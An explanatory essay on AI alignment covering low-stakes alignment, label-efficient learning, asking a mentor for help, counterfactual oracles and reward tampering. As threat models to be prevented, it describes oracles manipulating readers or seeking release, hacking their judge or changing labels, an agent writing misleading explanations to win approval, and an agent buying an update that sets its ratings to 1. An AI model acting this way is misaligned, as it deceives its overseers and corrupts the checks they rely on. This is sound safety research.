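In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes the conditions under which none of this matters much. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This rules out contaminated drugs. It also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, so that when they start to misbehave, retraining changes their behavior before anything irreversible happens.

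His formal version considers T decisions. U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step, and ρ is the most that a single output can change this utility. Training has a latency of k steps, which means that by the time the system decides at step t + k, it has learned from everything up to step t. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where the O allows for a constant factor.

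The bound is only informative if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose no purchase can cost more than $100, training lags by 1,000 decisions, and the constant is 1. After a million decisions the bound permits a gap of $100 million, or $100 a decision, which is no restriction because that is already the most a purchase can cost. After 100 million decisions it permits $10 a decision, but an agent that makes 100,000 decisions a month would take 83 years to get there. If training lagged by only 10 decisions, the permitted gap after a million would be $1 a decision. Such a short lag is hard to achieve when reviews are rare, because at ε = 0.001% the agent makes 100,000 decisions on average between reviews.

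Christiano's argument that this goal is achievable breaks a long-run loss into single decisions. Let y_t be the system's actual output and y*_t the aligned model's. Because U_t assumes aligned behavior afterwards, the utility after the actual output at one step equals the utility of the aligned output at the next, or U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t). The differences then add up, and the total shortfall is

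Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

If developers had a perfect measure of U_t, they could train the system to reduce each term. For convex problems, in which gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution, stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps) keeps the total within the required bound. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano argues that if training can't find the best network, this limits the aligned model as well as the unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He calls this argument heuristic and acknowledges that nobody can compute the real U_t, since the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

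Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and thousands of tiny steps. Things could still go badly wrong there if people could not understand the steps, but the low-stakes assumption removes the need to get rare decisions right the first time. He divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the handling of catastrophes, and he began with low stakes partly because he did not know how to state the other half precisely. A commenter on the essay later said the low-stakes half was mostly solved, but did not name the techniques.

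### Learning from a few labels

Reviews are also training data, so the designers will want to know how fast a system can improve with so few of them. Online learning, the study of algorithms that have to perform while they learn, has precise answers for simple systems. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies an algorithm that can look up the right answer only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also present the method in their textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

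The algorithm chooses among N fixed rules, such as "always buy from the cheapest approved supplier". Each rule starts with a weight of 1. For every decision, the algorithm picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights and follows it, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If the coin lands heads, the algorithm learns the loss l that each rule would have had and multiplies that rule's weight by e^(−ηl/ε), where η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by ε is the same correction as in the estimate of average loss.

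Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. With suitable settings and at most m labels, the textbook proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T decisions is no more than

2T√(ln N / m) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / m).

The guarantee holds for any sequence of right answers, even one that depends on the algorithm's past choices. The limit on regret per decision depends on the number of labels, not the number of decisions, so 1,000 labels support the same guarantee for a million decisions as for a billion. But the guarantee is weak. With 100 rules and δ at 5%, 1,000 labels limit the regret to about 0.70 per decision, where the worst possible loss is 1. Reducing the limit to 0.07 takes 100,000 labels.

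With two possible answers, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.14T/√m on some sequence. That is about 4,400 extra mistakes in a million decisions with 1,000 labels, and about 44,000 with 10. Learning can be much faster when one rule never makes a mistake, because the upper bound on regret per decision then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

The share of decisions that need a label can even fall towards zero. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a number of labels growing just slightly faster than the logarithm of T is enough for Hannan consistency, which means that average regret eventually vanishes. The conference version, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), gives a sufficient number on the order of (ln T)(ln ln T)². This expression only rises from about 95 for a million decisions to about 190 for a billion. However, average regret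 may take a very long time to vanish, as the figures for 1,000 labels suggest.

Choosing which decisions to label can reduce the number of labels needed without giving up the worst-case guarantee. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents an algorithm that collects enough labels in hard cases but far fewer in easy ones. When one rule is strictly better than the others on average, the algorithm needs at most roughly √T labels for T decisions, or about 1,000 for a million.

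Getting the answer before acting also helps. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), an algorithm that asks about a decision learns the best action in time to take it. Its regret with k queries is at most the smaller of 2T√(2 ln N / k) and 2T² ln N / k², provided k is large enough. For a million decisions, 100 rules and 100,000 queries, the first expression is about 19,000 and the second is about 920. Counterfactual oversight gives up this advantage so that the AI can act faster.

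All of these results compare the algorithm with a rule that faces the same situations. If the purchasing agent bankrupts the hospitals in its second month, the rule is then also judged on its purchases for bankrupt hospitals, so the agent may appear to do fine. When mistakes are permanent, a useful theorem has to compare the history the algorithm produces with the one the rule would have produced.

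### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves such a theorem for a system that learns to imitate a person in a world that never resets, where the person may act partly at random. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever it sees the person act. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight, where α is a small number the designers choose.

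The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any leading model assigns to it. Suppose one model of Hugh gives the usual supplier a probability of 0.9 and the cheap one 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator buys from the usual supplier with probability 0.6 and from the cheap one with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks Hugh to choose. It therefore asks more often when the models' predictions differ more, and it never takes an action on its own if a leading model gives Hugh zero probability of taking it.

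The main assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call realizability, is that the true model of the person is on the list. If w is its initial weight, the chance that it always stays among the leading models is at least 1 − α/w. The probability of asking shrinks over time, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes over the imitator's whole life is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. While the true model remains among the leading models, the imitator's choices converge to the person's. The most relevant result for safety is that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge also stays unlikely with the imitator, as long as an action has the same effects whichever of them takes it.

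The results of a simulation were more encouraging than the bounds. The imitator recommended restaurants for a travel agency with three fussy clients, each of whom would quit on strong evidence that the recommendations did not match their tastes. It had about half a million models to choose from, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked about roughly 4% of the clients' requests.

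If the half-million models start out equally likely, however, the theorem limits the sum of cubed probabilities in this example only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far above the sum's maximum possible value of 32,768. The bound on unlikely events is also loose, falling below 1 only for events that would have a probability of around e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) under the human's own behavior. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak and that the realizability assumption is often unrealistic. They suggest letting the human act for a while at the start, which can quickly raise the weight of the true model.

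Realizability also raises the question of ontology again. The imitator's list of models must already include an accurate model of Hugh, whereas estimating the average loss did not require the system to model him at all.

### Keeping the total risk small

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of models and address catastrophe directly. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

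Average and total risk can differ greatly. An agent with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe at each decision looks very safe on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million decisions is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections with two possible actions in each, and a wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that uses 1,000 queries to learn 1,000 sections must guess in the other 9,000. Over a million decisions, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices and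 has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. No single mistake is very dangerous, so a sample of them would hardly look alarming.

The agent can succeed if two assumptions hold. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes. Second, the problem must allow what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor chose in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent queries the mentor at random to learn which policy fits the mentor's behavior. It also queries whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The random queries keep the number of mistakes down, and the distance check limits how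 dangerous each mistake can be.

Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows. The rate depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million decisions with one feature, that is about 100,000 queries, 100 times as many as a review probability of 0.1% would produce. With ten features it is about 720,000, so the mentor would make most of the decisions.

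An agent that avoids catastrophe must also get things done, and the 2024 paper left open whether it could earn a high reward too. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and a beginner cannot tell which is which. An agent that learns only by trying things will therefore fail in some environments, but a mentor can point out the right action.

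The 2025 theorem covers environments with an unlimited number of states, no resets and irreversible mistakes. Regret compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell no longer gets credit for doing as well as possible there. Both the regret per step and the share of steps with queries go to zero. The proof uses ideas from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues to turn any suitable algorithm for ordinary online learning into one that works with sparse labels, then makes the algorithm ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof also shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general earns a high reward.

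Two earlier results from 2019, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, required a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them. In return, Kosoy's agent could outperform an imperfect mentor if the mentor took only safe actions and sometimes took the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Their regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps (T) and ten features (n), the bound is still about half the maximum regret.

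Local generalization may be the hardest assumption to satisfy in the hospitals. Two drug orders can be identical except for a decimal point that makes one lethal. If the agent's measure of distance treats them as near neighbors, the agent will copy the mentor's answer from one to the other without asking. Random sampling would not reliably catch the lethal order either, but it would not depend on the agent recognizing that the order was unfamiliar.

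The theorems about catastrophe also assume that the agent waits for the mentor's answer, so a human has to respond before every unfamiliar decision. How reassuring the theorems are depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

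## How does a counterfactual oracle use erased answers?

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. People are free to ignore its answers, but they act on the ones they believe, and their actions can determine whether an answer turns out to be right. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes dealing with this by a random draw, much like the coin that sends orders to Hugh. The paper's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when the draw hides its answer from everyone.

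### How an answer can bring about what it predicts

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted oracle that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. The prediction may bankrupt the company, and the oracle then gets a perfect score for accuracy. A system that maximizes its score has a reason to look for such self-confirming predictions. Confining the oracle does not rule out more direct manipulation either. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, readers are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the oracle.

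Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that can affect the world only through its answers. They also assume that at least one possible answer, e, would get people to release it, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore answer e to any question. They reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

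A better scoring rule does not solve the problem. Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected score for reporting what they believe, but only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Suppose a company's chance of failing is 30% plus half of whatever probability the oracle publishes. A forecast of 60% is self-confirming, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of failure to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting 100%, which makes failure more likely and still overstates the risk.

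*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring prediction is almost never self-confirming. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that such rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of scoring rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

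### Scoring only the unread answers

The counterfactual oracle keeps the scoring rule but changes when it applies. People ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random draw then decides whether the erasure event E happens. Usually it does not. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and scores the answer against it. With I_E equal to 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, the reward is

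R = I_E · S(F, o).

Here S is a proper scoring rule for numbers, which means that its expected value is highest when o is the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g provides one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

If F has expected value m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m. With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², so maximizing it is the same as minimizing squared error as long as the oracle cannot influence F.

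Erasure ensures that it cannot. Averaging over both kinds of episode, the expected reward for answer o is

P(E) × (expected value of S(F, o) given E).

Episodes in which people read the answer add nothing to this, whatever the answer is. In the others nobody reads o, so o cannot change F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where the E outside the brackets stands for expected value. The best answer is therefore

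o = E(F | E),

the value to expect in a world where nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies every possible answer's expected reward by the same amount, so the best answer is the same at one in ten as at one in a million. The escape message e is no longer worth sending, because it can only persuade someone in an episode that carries no reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram whose arrows represent causes. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at 0, so no arrow leads to it from the state of the world. When the answer stays hidden, it has no arrow to the world. The oracle so never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. This analysis assumes that the oracle is perfectly rational and considers only what its answer causes.

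People can only ask questions for which they can specify F precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, to have something to score. They can put several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

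### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, given only which company the question was about. Company i made a profit of 26 − i if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction.

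Company 20's profit is 6 if the answer is erased. If the network publishes 6, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-confirming prediction x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. A network that learned from the profits that follow published predictions would gradually drift toward 10.5. After a profit of 7.8, it would predict 7.8, the profit would rise to 8.88, and so on.

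The counterfactual network learned only from erased episodes. Its error went to zero in those episodes but not in the published ones, because it kept predicting what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Even a perfectly trained network's prediction differs from the published profit by 30% of the company's unpublished profit. If questions are spread evenly over the 26 companies, the mean squared error for published answers therefore settles at about 19. The experiment confirms the derivation, but it is a poor test of safety because such a simple network could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

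An investor who wants to know what company 20 will actually earn is worse off with an answer of 6 than with a self-confirming answer of 10.5. But when the answer is a warning, people often want it to differ from what happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should ideally prove false because someone acted on them. If a counterfactual oracle tells hospitals that they will run out of gloves in March, they can order early and prevent the shortage.

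The same work describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the world the system uses for planning, so people never lose an answer. But the designers then have to represent "nobody reads the answer" inside the system's model, which looks like a small case of ontology identification. Real erasures avoid this problem, just as real reviews save the designers from having to define Hugh, because the system learns from the results of episodes that actually happen.

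### Erasure as selection for training

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the episode was randomly selected for training. In those episodes, the system compares the oracle's output with the correct answer, called a label, and learns from the difference. As with sampled reviews, training continues during use, on a representative sample of episodes.

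Engineers usually assume that a label does not depend on the output it will grade. Dai makes this an explicit requirement. The output must stay in protected storage until the label exists, though the labeler may see the question. Suppose a radiologist labels scans for a diagnostic program. If she sees the program's diagnosis first and tends to defer to it, the program can raise its measured accuracy by being more convincing. She can prevent this by labeling the scan before anyone opens the program's answer. The program can then improve only by predicting her diagnosis.

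Historical data can't replace erased episodes, even though both have independent labels. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the oracle's predictions never affected the outcomes in a historical data set, so such data can't determine what the oracle will do once people start to act on its answers. It might predict the world including its own influence, or the world as it would have been without the prediction. Erased episodes come from the period of real use, when people would normally have read the answer, so they train the oracle to ignore the influence of its answers in that setting.

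Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the design both safe and useful without qualification. An oracle could perform badly, even malignly, while it adjusts to new conditions. If it can predict people only approximately, the approximation might behave like a person with non-human values. Whoever controls the labels in the future could also exploit the oracle.

### Who reads the answer when it counts

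Counterfactual oversight can lack this protection, even though it also learns from a few random episodes. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, whereas an approval-directed agent's reward is the rating of a human who has looked at its action. The agent therefore has an incentive to sway that human.

Suppose the purchasing agent attaches a short explanation to each order. It predicts that Hugh would rate the glove order 0.6 with an honest explanation and 0.9 with one that leaves out the reports of forced labor. The agent picks the option with the highest predicted rating, so it writes the misleading explanation. It chooses explanations this way for every order. Selecting orders at random makes Hugh's few reviews representative, but he still gives higher ratings to orders with more persuasive explanations.

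Everitt and colleagues say that act-based agents, which include approval-directed agents, have the same causal structure as supervised learning, in which labels don't depend on the system's output. That structure fits an agent that predicts what a person would do. An agent whose reviewer sees what it did is closer to reward modeling, another design in their survey, in which human feedback depends on the system's earlier behavior.

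The two designs can be combined by having the oracle predict a human verdict on a fixed question. For the gloves, it would work like this:

1. The hospitals' staff write the question, which asks Hugh to rate the usual supplier and the new one on the facts in the file.
2. The oracle predicts both ratings, and the system locks the prediction away.
3. If the coin comes up tails, the system opens the prediction and buys from the supplier with the higher predicted rating. The oracle earns nothing.
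4. If the coin comes up heads, the prediction stays locked. Hugh answers the question himself, the hospitals follow his verdict, and a program scores the prediction by its distance from his ratings.

Hugh never sees the prediction, so it can't sway him, and the oracle's best answer is the verdict he would reach without it. The fourth step also differs from the original coin procedure on Arbital, in which the agent acts on its estimate even when Hugh will review the order. If Hugh finds 50,000 expensive gloves already in the storeroom, he can tell what the agent predicted, and may approve the purchase because nobody can undo it. Locking the prediction away prevents this, but the hospitals have to wait for Hugh's verdict on the few orders he reviews.

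| Design | When does the output earn a reward? | Does the judge see the output first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Always | People read it and can change the outcome |
| Counterfactual oracle | When the answer is erased | No |
| Approval-directed agent | When a human reviews the action | Yes |
| Oracle predicting a human verdict | When the prediction is erased and a human answers | No |

Armstrong's *Contest* drew proposals of this kind in 2019 by offering $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be safe and useful to ask an oracle. In one entry, the oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and the system then does it. If the prediction is erased, the committee meets and makes a real recommendation. The committee can also recommend asking the oracle what would happen after some action X, provided that people really do X if that answer is erased.

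In the glove example, staff wrote the question and listed the options. If a machine instead searches thousands of possible orders and explanations for the one with the highest predicted rating, it will again favor whatever would impress Hugh, even if each prediction is honest. The committee entry avoids this because the oracle predicts a recommendation that people would write, but the system would then propose only what the committee would have thought of.

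Another entry tries to raise that limit. When an answer is erased, a human works out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program compares the result with the oracle's hidden answer. Commenters worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in ways that make the human's final answer easier to predict. One reply was that the oracle gains nothing by doing so if it cares only about its score on each separate question, an assumption that much of the design also depends on.

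### Learning from rare rewards

Michaël Trazzi and others objected that an oracle with so few rewards would learn very slowly. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot their network's progress against the number of erased episodes, which leaves out the episodes without an erasure. If the chance of erasure is 1%, 500 erased episodes take about 50,000 questions.

The zeros could also mislead a learning algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on the answer. Under squared error, the best possible score is 0, so an episode that earns 0 because people read the answer looks the same as a perfect prediction. Early in training, the oracle might also try answers more or less at random and hit on one that persuades its readers to release the oracle.

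The simplest reply is to skip learning when people read the answer, as the network in the experiment did. Designers can also train the oracle on past data until it is useful, and rely on erasures only to keep it up to date. Nothing in training favors the escape message, and a random string of characters is extremely unlikely to persuade anyone. This last point is less reassuring for an oracle that has learned to write from human text, since even its early mistakes would be in fluent prose.

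### Can the oracle corrupt its judge?

The derivation assumes that the automatic judge works as intended. In a comment on Dai's essay, Alex Turner objected that the judge is a physical machine that the oracle might be able to affect. Making the judge hard to hack is then the same kind of task as building a secure box, and the designers would still be running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

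Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller than in ordinary training if the answer sits in a memory buffer and a simple program measures its distance from an independent label. That is plausible for share prices or Hugh's ratings, where the program only has to subtract, but less so for written answers. One entry in *Contest* had the oracle predict the best posts on a research forum and used a machine-learning model to compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Its author acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model.

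Christiano replied that gradient descent would not push the oracle towards hacking the judge. He considered this a question of inner alignment, which is whether training produces a system that pursues the objective it was trained on. Dai explained that training could produce a system that minimizes the real distance between its answer and the label, or one that minimizes the number the judge reports. The two systems behave identically in every episode without hacking, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

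Dai then noticed that even the first system might try to reduce the distance by changing the label. The designers want a system that minimizes the distance while treating the label as beyond its control, even if it could alter it. Dai thought such an agent would be rather unnatural, which made the problem harder than he had expected. He added a note to the essay saying he had changed his mind about the judge. With erasure, the oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, but the argument that it will leave the judge and the label alone has to come from how training works.

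### Several oracles at once

The derivation also assumes that erasing an answer removes its influence. A commenter on Dai's essay imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and independently choose at random which answers to erase. When one group erases an answer, the others have usually published theirs, so each oracle learns from market outcomes that the other oracles influenced.

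In the example of the 26 companies, suppose two oracles predict the profit of company 20, and investors react to whichever prediction they can see. When the first oracle's answer is erased, investors usually see the second oracle's answer, b, and the profit is 4.2 + 0.6b. Each oracle therefore learns to predict the profit that results from the other's answer. If one answer is always visible when the other is erased, both oracles settle at 10.5, the self-confirming answer that erasure was supposed to avoid. If each answer instead has an independent 1% chance of being erased, both are occasionally hidden together, but this only lowers the result to about 10.4.

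Rubi and Johannes give the example of two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that both ask their oracles about semiconductor prices. They add that a single oracle can have the same problem. Users whose answer is erased will want to ask again in slightly different words, and if they read the second answer, the label for the first comes from a world the oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke's ban on repeating a question after an erasure covers the obvious cases, but related questions can reveal much the same information.

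If everyone used the same random draw, all the answers on a topic would be erased together, and both oracles in the example would learn the right answer, 6. One company could do this easily, but competitors would find it difficult because they would all have to go without a forecast at the same moment.

The oracle could instead predict a world in which no oracle exists. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would want to build one, so the designers would have to suppose that oracles are impossible. We might still learn something about alignment research from that world, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI. A commenter suggested supposing only that nobody can read any oracle's predictions, which is closer to real life. Either way, the designers lose the main advantage of erasure. No episode takes place in a world without readable oracles, so the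 system has nothing to train on and has to construct that world from its own model.

### Caring only about the present question

The oracle gets no reward in an episode where people read its answer, but that answer can affect what they ask next. The design is therefore safe only if the oracle is episodic, or myopic, meaning that it cares only about its score on the present question. In *Contest*, Armstrong requires that the oracle run for one episode, receive its reward by the end, and answer no other questions in between.

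The zero reward does not protect against an oracle that also considers its reward on later questions. Suppose it expects 1,000 more questions, and each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. By distorting its present answer, it can lead readers to ask easier questions, which lowers its squared error on each by 0.1. The distortion adds 10 to its squared error if the present answer is erased, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The expected gain is 0.99 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1, so the oracle does better by distorting its answer. Making erasure rarer doesn't help, because it reduces the loss and the gain by almost the same factor.

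Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the training method. In the comments on Dai's essay, a user called Ofer described an algorithm that randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails. Over time, only models that succeed in episode after episode would remain, which favors models that make their later episodes easier. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, which changes the model to reduce its error on the current episode. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimize performance within an episode, at least roughly.

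Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was less confident. Even if training never rewards a model for looking past the episode, models that care about the longer term might be simpler or easier to find through training. The boundary between episodes is also blurred in the real world, and a system that plans ahead within an episode may keep planning across it. Rubi and Johannes think many training procedures may well produce myopia by default, but they write that nobody knows how to guarantee it.

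### Blindness to consequences

Rubi and Johannes argue that an oracle's safety comes from choosing its predictions without considering their effects. They call such an oracle consequence-blind. A counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind, and answering questions about an imaginary world does not guarantee this. For example, someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may choose the answer that will impress friends in the real world, even though the question is about a fictional one.

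Erasure works on the oracle's objective. The oracle may know that people usually read its answers, but it gets no reward from that. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the more thorough approach of removing this knowledge from its model of the world, but such an oracle would be difficult to build. The designers would have to find and remove the part of the model that represents the oracle itself, or censor the training data so heavily that the oracle could never infer its own existence. It might infer this just from learning that machines can make predictions.

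Myopia may not be enough either if the oracle reasons acausally, treating its own choice as evidence about what similar systems will choose. It might then give a slightly worse answer now because doing so would indicate that its past and future copies are also giving answers that help one another. Such an oracle could behave exactly like a safe one throughout training.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the predictor's incentive to steer decisions without erasing any answers. Its design covers predictions of what would happen under each available action. Suppose a decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. If a single predictor with a logarithmic score reports honestly, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the predictor expects a score of −0.69. If it falsely reports a 20% chance for action 1, the decision-maker takes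 action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the predictor expects a better score of −0.56.

With two predictors, Hudson scores each one by its own accuracy minus the other's, and the decision-maker believes the more favorable prediction for each action. If one predictor now reports 20% for action 1 and the other honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker still takes action 1. The dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22. Steering people towards a more predictable action would not help either predictor, because the other would benefit equally and the two benefits would cancel. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. In toy experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that the models had already learned. The main proof assumes that every predictor has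 access to the true probabilities, which real predictors would not have.

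## Does the AI learn the overseer's judgment or the recorded rating?

When Hugh reviews an order, he forms an opinion and types a number, which a database stores as the recorded rating. The predictor learns only from that rating. This is convenient for the designers, who can point to a database field without first finding Hugh in the AI's model. It is also risky, because an action can change the recorded rating without changing Hugh's opinion.

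### Why a record makes a good target

V did not specify who the operator is or what counts as reflection. Christiano writes on Arbital that supervised learning "addresses both questions", though he adds that it raises many new issues. Under supervised learning, the operator is whoever enters the ratings, and reflection is whatever thinking that person does before rating.

Christiano linked the first question to ontology identification, so his claim implies that examples can replace an explicit solution to that problem. They can because the predictor may use any model of the world that forecasts the numbers well. One predictor might represent Hugh as a man who worries about forced labor, while another might represent him as thousands of patterns in his emails. If both predict 0.2 for the cheap gloves and Hugh enters 0.2, the designers don't need to know how either predictor represents him.

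A recorded target also exposes mistakes. If the predictor outputs 0.8 and Hugh enters 0.3, the squared error is 0.25, and training can reduce it. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made a similar point in an online discussion with Kosoy, who hoped to infer people's values by treating them as imperfectly rational agents. Taylor doubted that this would work, partly because no feedback would reveal a faulty inference, so the designers would have to get both decision theory and human psychology right on the first attempt. Short-term predictions of human behavior are easier to trust because anyone can compare them with what people later do. Kosoy agreed that testing inferred values is very hard, and suggested testing them on simple, formally specified scenarios.

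New ratings should also help the predictor stay accurate when the AI's ontology changes. An AI that maximizes diamond has to decide what counts as carbon when it discovers nuclei, and it can't check that decision against anything in its input. Suppose the purchasing agent replaces a model built from atoms with one built from quantum fields. At a review probability of 0.1%, Hugh still enters about 100 ratings a month, and the new model has to predict them as well as the old one did. If the new model no longer represents Hugh correctly, its errors will grow within days and training will correct them.

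The predictor may not need a very accurate model of Hugh to avoid the worst mistakes. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Act based agents* that it takes "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that people would not approve of an AI killing its user. He writes elsewhere on Arbital that even a fairly weak system could learn that Hugh tends to dislike losing control. To guard against deeper misunderstandings, Hugh can give a high rating to the action "consult Hugh". If this is right, it hardly matters whether the AI's model of Hugh is imprecise about borderline cases, because most dangerous actions are ones he would clearly reject.

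### Two readings of the same log

Let J(a) be Hugh's judgment of action a, and L(a) the number recorded in the log. J and L are equal as long as the review process works normally, so a thousand honest ratings fit "predict J" and "predict L" equally well. J and L differ only when an action affects the log.

A change of ontology can force the agent to choose between Hugh's judgment and the recorded rating. Suppose its early model has a single variable, "rating", for both Hugh's opinion and the database entry. The agent later learns how the review software works, and its new model has a variable for each. Then a supplier offers an update that would set every stored rating to 1, including any that Hugh enters for the update itself. Hugh would think the purchase deserved 0.1. The table gives the rating the agent predicts for each decision if it makes that decision.

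| Decision | Old model | New model, if "rating" means Hugh's judgment | New model, if "rating" means the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy gloves from the usual supplier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Buy the cheap gloves | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Keep the present review software | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Buy the update | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that predicts Hugh's judgment keeps the present software, and one that predicts the stored number buys the update. An agent that is unsure and averages the two predictions buys it if it gives the stored-number reading a probability above two-thirds. This is the diamond AI's rebinding problem again. New ratings keep the agent's predictions accurate in the first three rows, where either reading works, but they don't determine its prediction in the fourth.

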